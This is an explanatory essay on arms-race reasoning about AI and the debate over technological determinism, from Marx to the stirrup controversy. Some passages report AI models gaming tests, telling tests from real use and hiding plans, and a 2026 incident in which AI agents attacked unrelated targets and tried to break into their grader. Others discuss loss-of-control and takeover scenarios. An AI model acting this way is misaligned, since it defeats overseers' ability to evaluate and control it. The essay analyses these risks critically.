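# The Idea That Whoever Controls Advanced Technology Controls the Future, and How It Drives Arms-Race Reasoning about AI

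## The argument and its premises

The racing argument is about powerful technologies, at present mostly artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the historical claim that technology shapes the society people live in, and concludes that a country or company should build the technology before its rivals do, even if haste makes it more dangerous. Presidents, ministers and company heads rely on this argument, but they usually state only a step or two and leave their listeners to supply the rest.

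The best-known statement of this idea came from Vladimir Putin, who spoke to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, at the start of the Russian school year. Putin said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he had argued that some countries have more people and better technology, so Russia must make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. François Hollande, then president of France, had put the idea more mildly that March, saying that nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow", as the French think tank Ifri recalled in *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics*.

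In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told an audience in Washington that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", and that even the large US defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He also ruled out a pause because "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In June he had called China's getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked this risk above worries about safety and lost jobs, according to Xiong Chaoran's *美财长大放厥词* (2026) on the Chinese news site Guancha.

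The other side can use the same reasoning. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI and gave this as the reason China pushes for leadership itself.

### The five premises

None of these speakers set out a complete argument. In full it has five premises and a conclusion:

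1. Technology largely decides what kind of society people live in.
2. Whoever leads in an advanced technology gains lasting power over others.
3. Those who refuse the technology, or slow it down, fall behind and lose the power to choose.
4. Someone will build it whatever any one actor does.
5. A rival's victory is worse than the added danger of going fast.

So each actor should build it first, even at some risk.

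"Technology" in these premises includes artifacts, such as muskets and computer chips; the techniques for making and using them, such as infantry drill and the methods for training an AI model; and the systems that support both, such as powder mills, power stations, data centres and the organisations that run them. A country can therefore own the artifacts and still lack most of the technology, and the country that leads in inventing something may not lead in using it.

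Premise 1 implies that anyone who cares what society becomes has to care about technology. In its strong forms it is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society changes to follow it. Under premise 2, the leader in technology gains power over everyone else, which gives people a reason to compete for the lead. The two premises are harder to reconcile than they first seem, because if technology determines how people live, it may also determine how the leader lives, whatever the leader wanted.

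Premise 3 rules out opting out for actors who would rather not compete. Premise 4 rules out preventing the technology altogether, so an actor who abstains changes only who builds it. The argument then relies on premise 5 to justify the risk.

A ruler about five centuries ago, whose neighbours had begun to arm their infantry with guns, could follow the same steps. Guns will change more than battles, since an army of gunners needs foundries, taxes and drilled commoners where the old army needed mounted nobles (1). The neighbour who masters guns first can take land and keep it (2). If the ruler refuses guns out of loyalty to the old order, a conqueror will soon destroy that order (3). Refusal will not stop the gunsmiths, who sell to anyone (4). Armed commoners may one day turn on the ruler, but conquest is worse (5). So the ruler buys guns quickly. Yet the ruler could avoid this conclusion at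 several points, for example by finding a strong ally or by matching the neighbours' arms without trying to surpass them.

How strong the conclusion is depends on what "lasting power" means. In the weak sense, it is an edge in trade or war that others can later wear down. In the strong sense, it is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and puts the strong sense at the centre of the case for racing to build it. The paper argues that a race needs a finishing line, which a decisive advantage provides and growth in gross domestic product does not. Losing is also much less frightening if the winner gains no such advantage,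 because other nations can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up. Evidence that technology brings power in the weak sense is therefore not enough to show that a country should accept grave risks to be first.

### Why going fast may be dangerous

The gun is a poor analogy for the danger in premise 5. A badly made musket may burst in a soldier's hands, but it has no aims of its own. The worry about AI concerns systems that act on aims, particularly superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. US official usage is broader. Since 29 September 2026, an executive order has required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What’s In A Name?* (2026). President Donald Trump's statement that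 "whoever wins super intelligence wins", quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, could therefore refer to any AI.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. It can arise because developers train modern systems by rewarding results that score well, rather than by writing out their aims. A system may then learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task the score was supposed to measure. More capable systems are better at the task but also better at finding ways around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment, the work of making systems act as intended, as an open scientific problem. It also cites experiments in which models could tell a test from real use, or gamed tests of their performance and learned to hide their plans to do so. A good test result from such a model is weaker evidence that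 it is safe.

The same document, published in February 2026, judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of escaping human control. An incident that July changed some minds. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but it does not flatter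 Amodei's own firm, since the essay admits to similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

Speed adds to the danger because it leaves less time to find faults in a model before it goes into use. AI also now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei warns that, if unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control what they are building. Rivalry makes both problems worse because anyone who pauses to check for problems may lose the lead.

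Some of the dangers do not depend on misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. A person or group could seize control of an obedient AGI and use it to dominate everyone else. A series of rapid disruptions could wear down a society until it collapses. Competing firms and states could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people are no longer in control. A country that believes premise 2 might also start a war to stop its rival from reaching AGI first, and the belief could cause this harm even if it is false. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that enough disruption could make humanity lose control of its affairs without any AI gaining control of them.

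A serious argument against slowing AI down is that safety researchers need capable systems to study, and those systems may also help with the research, so a slowdown could delay safety work too. Amodei accepts that this argument was once decisive. When people first called for a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Studying them to understand later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei thinks the models of 2026 are rich enough to learn from, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the argument favoured speed only until systems became worth studying, which they now are.

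The wording of premise 5 hides a further difficulty. It sets an outcome, the rival's victory, against a mere increase in danger. A fair comparison has to ask how much racing changes the chance of each. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a rival's victory from q₀ to q₁ and raises the chance of disaster from r₀ to r₁, and let L and D stand for how bad the rival's victory and the disaster would be. Racing then gives the smaller expected loss only if

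(q₀ − q₁) × L > (r₁ − r₀) × D.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that racing cuts the rival's chance of winning from 40 to 30 per cent and raises the chance of disaster from 5 to 20 per cent. Even if losing to the rival would be exactly as bad as the disaster, racing is the worse choice, because it raises the chance of disaster by fifteen points and lowers the rival's chance of winning by only ten. Racing would be the better choice only if the rival's victory were more than one and a half times as bad as the disaster, which is hard to maintain if the disaster is human extinction. With other numbers, racing could be the better choice. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter is a claim about L alone, which is not enough to determine whether racing is the better choice.

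### Accepting some premises and not others

The premises of the racing argument are separate claims, and each can be true while another is false, though people often accept or reject the argument whole. For example, someone who believes that editing the genes of human embryos would transform society accepts premise 1 for that technology. If they therefore campaign for a worldwide ban and expect it to hold, they deny premise 4. Putin's own speech differed from the conclusion that listeners drew from it. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017) reports that, right after the line about ruling the world, he said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge. One may doubt the promise, but a person who sincerely held that view would accept premise 2 and look for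 a way to stop anyone from winning.

Amodei comes close to holding premises 3, 4 and 5 together while rejecting a flat-out race. In January 2026, by Semafor's summary, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and still insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but now wants companies to slow the growth in what AI can do so that safety work can keep up, which the essay calls "pacing". These positions are consistent if the leading companies in democratic countries slow down together, so that none falls behind the others, and if limits on the sale of advanced chips to China protect the lead over Beijing, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace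 AI development* sets out. The lead would then give democracies time to be cautious, but they would have little such time if China were only a few weeks behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further. For the sake of argument, they grant four assumptions made by advocates of racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or will. They still reject racing, because it raises the chance of several different catastrophes that the winner would suffer along with everyone else. None of the five premises concerns timing, but anyone who applies the racing argument to AI needs something like the first assumption, because an advantage fifty years away is a weak reason to cut corners today.

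Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the rival's conduct is fixed. They argue that a country's own choices, including its offers of cooperation and its threats, affect whether its rival races at all. Advocates of racing tend instead to picture a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be warranted against an opponent who was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

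Refuting the racing argument would remove only one reason to build AI quickly. A company may also hurry for profit, and a government may hurry because it hopes for cures and economic growth, without either thinking about a rival.

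## What technological determinism claims

Premise 1 of the racing argument, that technology largely determines what kind of society people live in, is part of an old debate about technological determinism. The term usually combines two claims. The autonomy claim is that technology develops by its own logic, so inventions follow one another in much the same order whatever people want. The shaping claim is that technology then changes society, creating new kinds of work, new classes and new forms of government.

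Either claim can be true without the other. The US government built the atomic bomb deliberately and at great expense, so the bomb is a poor example of autonomous technology, but it still transformed relations between states. Other inventions have almost no effect on the societies that produce them, such as the small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century.

Premise 1 needs only the shaping claim. The autonomy claim lends support to premise 4, that someone will build the technology anyway.

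### Marx, Veblen and Ellul

In a well-known sentence from *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He reasoned that when people acquire new productive forces, they change how they produce things and therefore how they earn a living, which changes all their social relations. He thought their ideas change too, because people form principles that suit those relations.

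Taken alone, the sentence is a very strong claim that technology shapes society. But it comes from an attack on the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, whom Marx accused of treating economic arrangements as expressions of timeless ideas. Marx replied that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen. Later in the same chapter, he puts class struggle at the centre of history and calls the revolutionary class the greatest productive power. His productive forces therefore include much more than machines, and scholars still disagree about whether he was a technological determinist.

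The mill is also an awkward example. The French historian Marc Bloch found that medieval lords often forbade their tenants to keep hand-mills, because tenants who had them could grind their grain without paying to use the lord's water-mill.

Thorstein Veblen, the American economist often credited with coining "technological determinism", thought that machines change society by changing people's habits of thought. In *The Theory of Business Enterprise* (1904) he argued that factory workers spend their days adjusting to equipment that responds only to physical cause and effect. They come to explain everything that way, and lose faith in conventions such as the owner's natural right to property. Business people deal in contracts and prices, so they keep the older beliefs. Veblen therefore expected industrial workers to drift towards socialism, but American factory workers took it up far less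 than German ones, who tended much the same machines.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, made perhaps the most sweeping version of the autonomy claim. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about what he called technique, meaning all the methods people have rationally developed for efficiency, in advertising and administration as much as in engineering. Ellul thought that once people know which method is the most efficient, they no longer really choose, because anyone who prefers another method loses out. He also thought that each technique creates problems that only further techniques can solve, so the system keeps growing. He meant this as a warning, and hoped that people who recognised their situation might resist it.

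His argument requires a single most efficient method, and often there isn't one. A factory owner who has to pay for workers' injuries will judge a different machine most efficient than an owner who doesn't. Somebody has to decide which costs count, and that decision is political. Anyone who counts more costs than their rivals do may still be at a disadvantage, but that pressure comes from the rivals, and an agreement or law that binds all the competitors could relieve it.

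### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, took up Marx's sentence and tested the two claims separately. He limited himself to the technology of production and its effect on the economic order, leaving out the effect of weapons on politics, so even if he was right, his essay does not show that military technology decides the fate of nations.

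Heilbroner believed that production technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". As evidence, he pointed to simultaneous discoveries, the small size of most advances, and scientists' ability to predict roughly what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He observed that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700.

Heilbroner explained this order by two constraints. Inventors are limited by the knowledge available in their time and by what its industry can make. A steam engine needs large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit one. Heilbroner thought Charles Babbage's calculating machine came too soon. Turning a single machine into a working technology requires many industries to change together, which requires specialised trades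 and a stock of capital that builds up slowly.

These constraints show that some inventions must come before others, as accurate ironwork had to come before useful steam engines. They do not show that a society with good ironwork will go on to build steam engines, or which of several possible inventions it will pursue next, so they do not establish that technology follows a single path. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies on the question and claimed only that his idea was plausible enough to deserve some.

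Heilbroner was more confident about the shaping claim. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, needed skilled craftsmen who could work at home and keep their own hours. The steam-driven factory needed less-skilled workers, all in one place for as long as the machinery ran, and managers to coordinate them, whereas a workshop had needed only a master. But the Soviet Union had the same kind of factories without private capitalists, so Heilbroner thought it would have been more accurate for Marx to write that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Similarly, he thought the computer would certainly bring technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could tell whether it would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar".

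People who want a democracy to lead in AI care most about who holds political power, a question Heilbroner thought technology leaves open. If he was right, the leading country's values could still matter a great deal. But if technology also determines political arrangements, a democracy that wins may end up with much the same institutions as the autocracy it beat.

Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, and he listed several ways society affects technology. Some societies invent much more than others. Incentives also affect what people invent. France and England both tried making machines from interchangeable parts but gave up for lack of government interest or demand. The United States succeeded, with government support, expensive labour and no guild tradition. Employers are also slow to buy labour-saving machinery where labour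 is cheap. Heilbroner held that the steam-mill created the industrial capitalist, but only after inventors who were also manufacturers had developed it.

He ended by describing determinism as a condition of a particular period. Markets had come to determine which improvements people made and how far these spread, while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". To most people, new machines therefore seemed to come from outside, without anyone having chosen them. If so, stronger public institutions could make premise 1 less true.

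### Stronger and weaker versions

*Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, reprinted Heilbroner's essay alongside newer ones. One contributor, the political scientist Bruce Bimber, thought that writers were using "technological determinism" for three different ideas.

On the normative reading, people come to treat efficiency and productivity as ends in themselves and stop arguing about what is right or fair. Technology rules them only in the sense that they have adopted its standards. Ellul's complaint is close to this reading. On the nomological reading, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future course for society, whatever anyone believes or wants. On the unintended-consequences reading, people choose but cannot foresee the results. For example, the first motorists wanted to travel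 faster and did not plan the suburbs that cars later made possible.

Bimber held that only the nomological reading is technological determinism. The normative reading traces events to people's attitudes, and unforeseen results show that the future is hard to predict, not that it is fixed. By this test Karl Marx was not a technological determinist, because in his account human motives drive history. Hardly anyone else passes the test, and Heilbroner certainly does not. Even so, the reading based on unforeseen results, which Bimber found least deterministic, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to win a race in order to shape what follows. Being able to build a technology first is less useful to people who cannot foresee how it will affect them.

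Smith and Leo Marx preferred a scale from hard to soft. According to Conley's course notes, *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, hard determinists attribute the power to cause change to technology itself, while soft determinists treat technology as one part of a social, economic, political and cultural whole. The scale sorts people's actual beliefs better than Bimber's strict test, but the view at the soft end is so mild that few historians would deny it. The publisher's description of Smith's book says that historians who closely study the origins of technologies generally find them to be social products that democracies can control.

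Leo Marx objected to language that treats technology as the cause of historical change. His example, quoted in The New Atlantis, was the statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to Northern cities. He argued that this wording credits a machine with starting events and draws attention away from the economic and political relations that were responsible. The first wave of that migration had also left the South before mechanical pickers were common. *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (The Frailest Thing, 2011) reports that he saw a political danger as well, because citizens who think of technology as the main force behind the future feel powerless and excused from making decisions about it.

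By 2015, "determinist" had become mostly a term of criticism. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance, observed that year that critics used it to dismiss whole classes of claims about technology. He proposed using it for any view that puts more emphasis than usual on technology's autonomy or its power to shape society. Under this definition, determinist claims can vary in strength, and each can be judged by how much autonomy or influence the evidence supports.

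Dafoe's typology also requires a definition of technology. The claim that factory technology produces managers could be false if "technology" means only machines, but it is trivially true if the word also covers the organisations that run the machines, because managers are then part of the technology by definition. Premise 1 can look stronger than it is when someone argues for it using the broad meaning and then applies it to a device.

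Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses Dafoe's distinction between strong and weak technological determinism to criticise forecasts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of the economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that every feedback in these forecasts makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people who see a threat organise, and their resistance can change the outcome. The objection shows that a forecast has to take resistance into account, but not that resistance would succeed. Jedlička does grant that deterministic thinking is useful for drawing attention to hard limits such as energy supply.

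### The stirrup and the knight

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American medievalist Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup produced feudalism, the arrangement in which a lord granted land to a follower, or vassal, in return for loyalty and military service. His claim did much to give technological determinism a bad name.

Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* sets out the steps of White's argument. In the 730s Charles Martel, the ruler of the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, learned of the stirrup and saw what it could do. White thought stirrups let a horseman brace himself, clamp a lance against his body and strike with the weight of the galloping horse instead of only the strength of his arm. Cavalry of this kind was worth far more than infantry, but warhorses were expensive to keep, so Martel gave his warriors land to support themselves. His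 successors spread the system across much of Europe.

White had taken most of this from Heinrich Brunner, a nineteenth-century German legal historian. Sloan (1994) explains in *The Stirrup Controversy* that Brunner had already attributed feudalism to a sudden need for cavalry, which he traced to Martel's wars with Muslim invaders from Spain. White rejected Brunner's explanation for this need but kept the rest of his account, so he needed another cause for the social revolution and proposed the stirrup.

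Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied in 1963 with a joint review, "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". Sawyer dealt with the stirrup, and Hilton with White's similar argument about the heavy plough and medieval farming. They accused White of resting familiar generalisations on a chain of dubious deductions from very little evidence. An essay on MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) judges Hilton's attack on the facts of the farming argument effective. By Hemming's account, White's main argument, about the stirrup, survived until 1970, when Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach each published extensive evidence against it from medieval sources, and Bachrach rebutted it point by point.

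To begin with, the dates were wrong. The military historian Steven Walton notes in *Stirrup Thesis* (2022) that the Franks widely adopted stirrups only well after Martel's victory over the Muslim army at Tours in 732, and that they fought that battle on foot. Cavalry charges with the lance became common in Europe only in the twelfth century, about four centuries after they had supposedly transformed the continent.

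The mechanism was also doubtful. In the 1980s Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a Roman cavalry saddle, which has four horns that hold the rider in place. Ann Hyland, a historian and experienced rider, tried one on her own horse, and they showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of a blow with the lance. Stirrups added less than 30 per cent, while the war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. Walton points out that anyone who thinks the stirrup remade society should explain why these larger improvements did not.

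Comparing countries gives a stronger objection, because it would hold even if White had been right about the Franks. Sloan points out that armies outside France used heavily armoured cavalry without stirrups long before 700, so the stirrup was not necessary for heavy cavalry. Sloan also notes that other countries later used such cavalry with stirrups and never became feudal, so the stirrup was not sufficient for feudalism.

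Causation may even have run the other way. The German historian Hans Delbrück argued around 1900 that good infantry depends on discipline, which a society has to foster, and that the Franks preferred to fight as individual heroes. Such warriors would choose the best equipment for single combat. Walton reports Stephen Morillo's more recent explanation that rulers of the period were less able to recruit and train professional infantry, so mounted warriors dominated because nobody else had much practice at fighting.

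White was a more careful determinist than this history suggests. He wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter", although elsewhere in it he called some consequences inevitable. He also thought that the Anglo-Saxons, who had stirrups but fought on foot at Hastings in 1066, lost their kingdom because they had failed to see what the device was for. Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, has developed the image of the door so that, as Jedlička describes it, people choose twice, once when they invent something and again when they adopt it. But the image leaves out the pressure from rivals. As Hastings shows, people are much less free to refuse a technology when they may suffer if their neighbours adopt it.

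The failure of White's theory shows how easily a neat story about one invention can pass for an explanation. Hemming found the theory nearly intact in a 2021 university textbook. Its failure does not refute determinism in general, since some other device may have had the effect White credited to the stirrup. In *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, Walton (2019) observes that fighters and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can adopt the same assumption without noticing.

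### The bicycle and its users

The main opposing view to determinism is social constructivism, which holds that social groups, with their interests and interpretations, decide what a technology becomes. Its standard example is the early history of the bicycle, which the sociologists Pinch and Bijker retold in *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984).

In hindsight that history looks like steady progress from the Ordinary, the dangerous high-wheeled machine of the 1870s, to the modern bicycle. Pinch and Bijker thought this impression came from knowing the ending. They asked what the Ordinary had meant to each group that had an interest in it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists, and opponents of cycling among these groups. The athletic riders saw the high wheel as fast and daring, and the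 danger was part of its appeal, but many women and older men saw it as unsafe. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility". No test could show that the Ordinary worked well, because the groups disagreed about what it was supposed to do.

According to Rosen's summary in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the disagreement took nineteen years to settle. By then, people took it for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a chain drive to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker called settling such a dispute "closure". A manufacturer can sometimes achieve closure just by advertising that a problem no longer exists, as some did with safety. In other cases, closure comes when people accept a device as the answer to a different problem.

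The air tyre is the best example of the latter. The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *The Social Construction*, an outline of the case for students, explains that John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Engineers found it impractical, many people thought it ugly, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. But speed mattered a great deal to those cyclists, and when air tyres proved faster, they won general acceptance as a way of gaining speed.

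Nick Clayton, a historian of cycling, later accused Pinch and Bijker of using unreliable histories, and the three argued over the details in the journal *Technology and Culture*. If the outline of the story is right, it is strong evidence against the autonomy claim. Engineering alone did not determine which design won, and a different one might have won if there had been fewer women cyclists or fewer races.

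It weakens the shaping claim much less, since a device that people have shaped can go on to reshape their lives. The air tyre also shows the limits of interpretation. In Pinch and Bijker's account, spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racing track, and fell silent when it beat every rival. People had invented the contest, but cyclists who wanted to win had to buy the new tyre, whatever they thought of it.

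### Momentum and scale

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, sought a position between the two camps. In his theory of technological momentum, people can shape a technological system fairly easily while it is young. As it grows, it acquires specialised machines, trained staff, large buildings and organisations whose survival depends on it. By then, the stronger influence runs from the system to society.

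Hughes' early example was the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, BASF built plants that used very high pressures to make ammonia, an ingredient of explosives and fertiliser. After the war its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and began making methanol and then petrol from coal. Synthetic petrol cost far more than petrol from oil, but by the early 1930s IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested too much to give it up easily. In 1933 it made an agreement with the new Nazi government, which guaranteed a price for the fuel. The earlier investment helps explain why the company's managers wanted this agreement, though the technology did not force them into it.

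Momentum of this kind comes from people with jobs, money and reputations at stake, so a large enough shock or a determined government can still change a system's direction. Doing so is much easier early on. This is a reason to be cautious about racing, because a society that builds a system in haste has less time to influence it before many people have a stake in keeping it as it is.

Dafoe suggested that determinists and constructivists disagree largely because they look at history at different scales. Pinch and Bijker traced one machine through about two decades and found people arguing, changing their minds and choosing. A historian who compares whole societies over thousands of years sees that farming peoples on different continents, with little or no contact, built cities, raised armies and collected taxes. Both descriptions can be correct. Dafoe accounts for the long-run pattern by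 arguing that individual choices may vary widely, but competition between societies removes many of their results.

Anyone who uses premise 1 therefore has to say which scale they mean. Decisions about racing to build AI involve a few governments and companies over several years, which is close to the scale at which historians of the bicycle found the most room for choice.

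## Does leading in a technology give control over society?

Even where people can choose what a technology becomes, a few may choose for everyone. Premise 2 of the racing argument is that whoever leads in an advanced technology gains lasting power over others. That power could take two forms. In control by design, builders fix choices into a technology, and others have to live with them. In control by lead, a country or company gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it.

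Advocates of racing often have both design and the lead itself in mind. In 2026 Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, wrote that democracies must lead in AI and can "shape the rules and norms" that govern it, which is a hope about design. Bessent fears that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which is a concern about the lead.

### Control by design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner compared new technologies to new laws because both can set a framework for public life that lasts for generations. Like Hughes, he thought people have the most freedom to shape a technology while it is new.

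Winner thought that some technologies also require a certain kind of politics from whoever owns them. The clearest case was the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that its owner needs a strict chain of command to guard it. A democracy that builds the bomb first must therefore accept that chain of command too.

Other examples concern the choices of people who build or install a technology. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made harvesting machines, was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. He spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, but by then the union was gone.

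Winner's most famous example is Robert Moses, who directed public building in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, Moses wanted them low to keep buses off the parkways, so that poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by bus, would have trouble reaching his seaside park at Jones Beach. If so, Moses had found a way to restrict access to the beach that needed no police and would continue after he left office.

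In *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced the story to two conversations in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge at eleven feet. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also found that parkways across the United States already banned buses and lorries, with apparently one exception, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and plenty of ordinary roads. Jones Beach still stayed white, for other reasons. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent fare kept many low-income families away.

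Later measurements partly support Caro and Winner. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* recounts that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges on one of Moses's parkways with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found Moses's substantially lower. This makes the supposed motive more believable, but not the supposed effect, since low bridges add little when a rule already bans buses. The bridges would matter more if a later government lifted the ban, because repealing a rule is much faster than raising two hundred bridges. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account.

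The iron moulders could not avoid McCormick's machines, whereas New Yorkers could take another road. Control by design seems to depend heavily on whether people have an alternative. It also depends on who can choose the design. Neither McCormick nor Moses led the world in any technology. McCormick already had power as the factory's owner, and Moses as a public official, and both used technology to extend it.

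### Who directs innovation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a broader version of the claim in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that a new technology can usually develop in several directions, and that the people who choose the direction largely decide who gains. They think the "productivity bandwagon", their name for many economists' expectation that higher productivity will eventually raise wages, works only under two conditions. The technology has to make employers want more workers, for example by creating new tasks instead of just doing old ones with fewer people. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share.

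Acemoglu and Johnson argue that better mills raised output in medieval England, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. In their account, British factory workers worked longer hours for most of the first century of industrialisation while their real wages hardly rose. Pay improved in the later nineteenth century, once railways and other new industries had created jobs and workers had won unions and votes. Economic historians disagree about how long British wages stagnated. But if Acemoglu and Johnson are roughly right, Britain led the world in cotton spinning during decades when its spinners gained little from it, so the nation's lead did not give most of its people any control.

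People who direct a technology can also fail to get the result they want. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. In 1879 he persuaded a congress in Paris that workers could dig a canal through Panama at sea level, without locks. Some engineers objected, but his prestige was too great for them to stop him. About 20,000 people died, mostly of disease, and his company went bankrupt.

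This work makes it important to ask who "we" are when a politician says that we must win the AI race. American companies choose what American AI does, and their choices may serve their customers and shareholders better than the voters on whose behalf the country is racing. Voters can influence American companies through law, but not Chinese ones. This is a fair reason to prefer a domestic leader, but only if voters get the laws passed.

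### From a lead to dominance

Control that comes from a technological lead doesn't depend on cunning design. Its strongest form is what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a lead large enough for world domination. The holder must be able to overcome all its rivals together and keep them from recovering, so having the best army is not enough. Bostrom thought the holder could form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

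An ordinary lead turns into such an advantage only if each of several steps succeeds. The developer must build AI that can do AI research, and this AI must speed up the developer's own work and so widen its lead. The developer or its government must then turn the better AI into weapons, cyberattacks or wealth before rivals can copy the AI, sabotage it or go to war to stop it. It must also be willing to use these against its rivals.

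Bostrom thought that whether a lead gives control depends a lot on how fast AI improves. When progress is faster, the same lead in time produces a larger lead in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

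Some people argue that a lost lead in AI can never be won back. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons. Thiessen points out that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. With AI, Brose says, it can be "impossible for you to ever catch up" once you have fallen behind. Thiessen attributes this to each generation of AI helping to build the next. Brose thinks the United States should be as careful as it can but must not slow down.

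The arithmetic supports Brose up to a point. A follower that is six months behind and improves in the same way never catches up while the leader keeps improving, but it reaches each level six months after the leader does. To turn this lead into permanent control, the leader has to use those six months to disarm the follower or block its progress. The gap may also close if the follower steals models or learns from published work, or if the leader runs into a limit such as the supply of chips or electricity.

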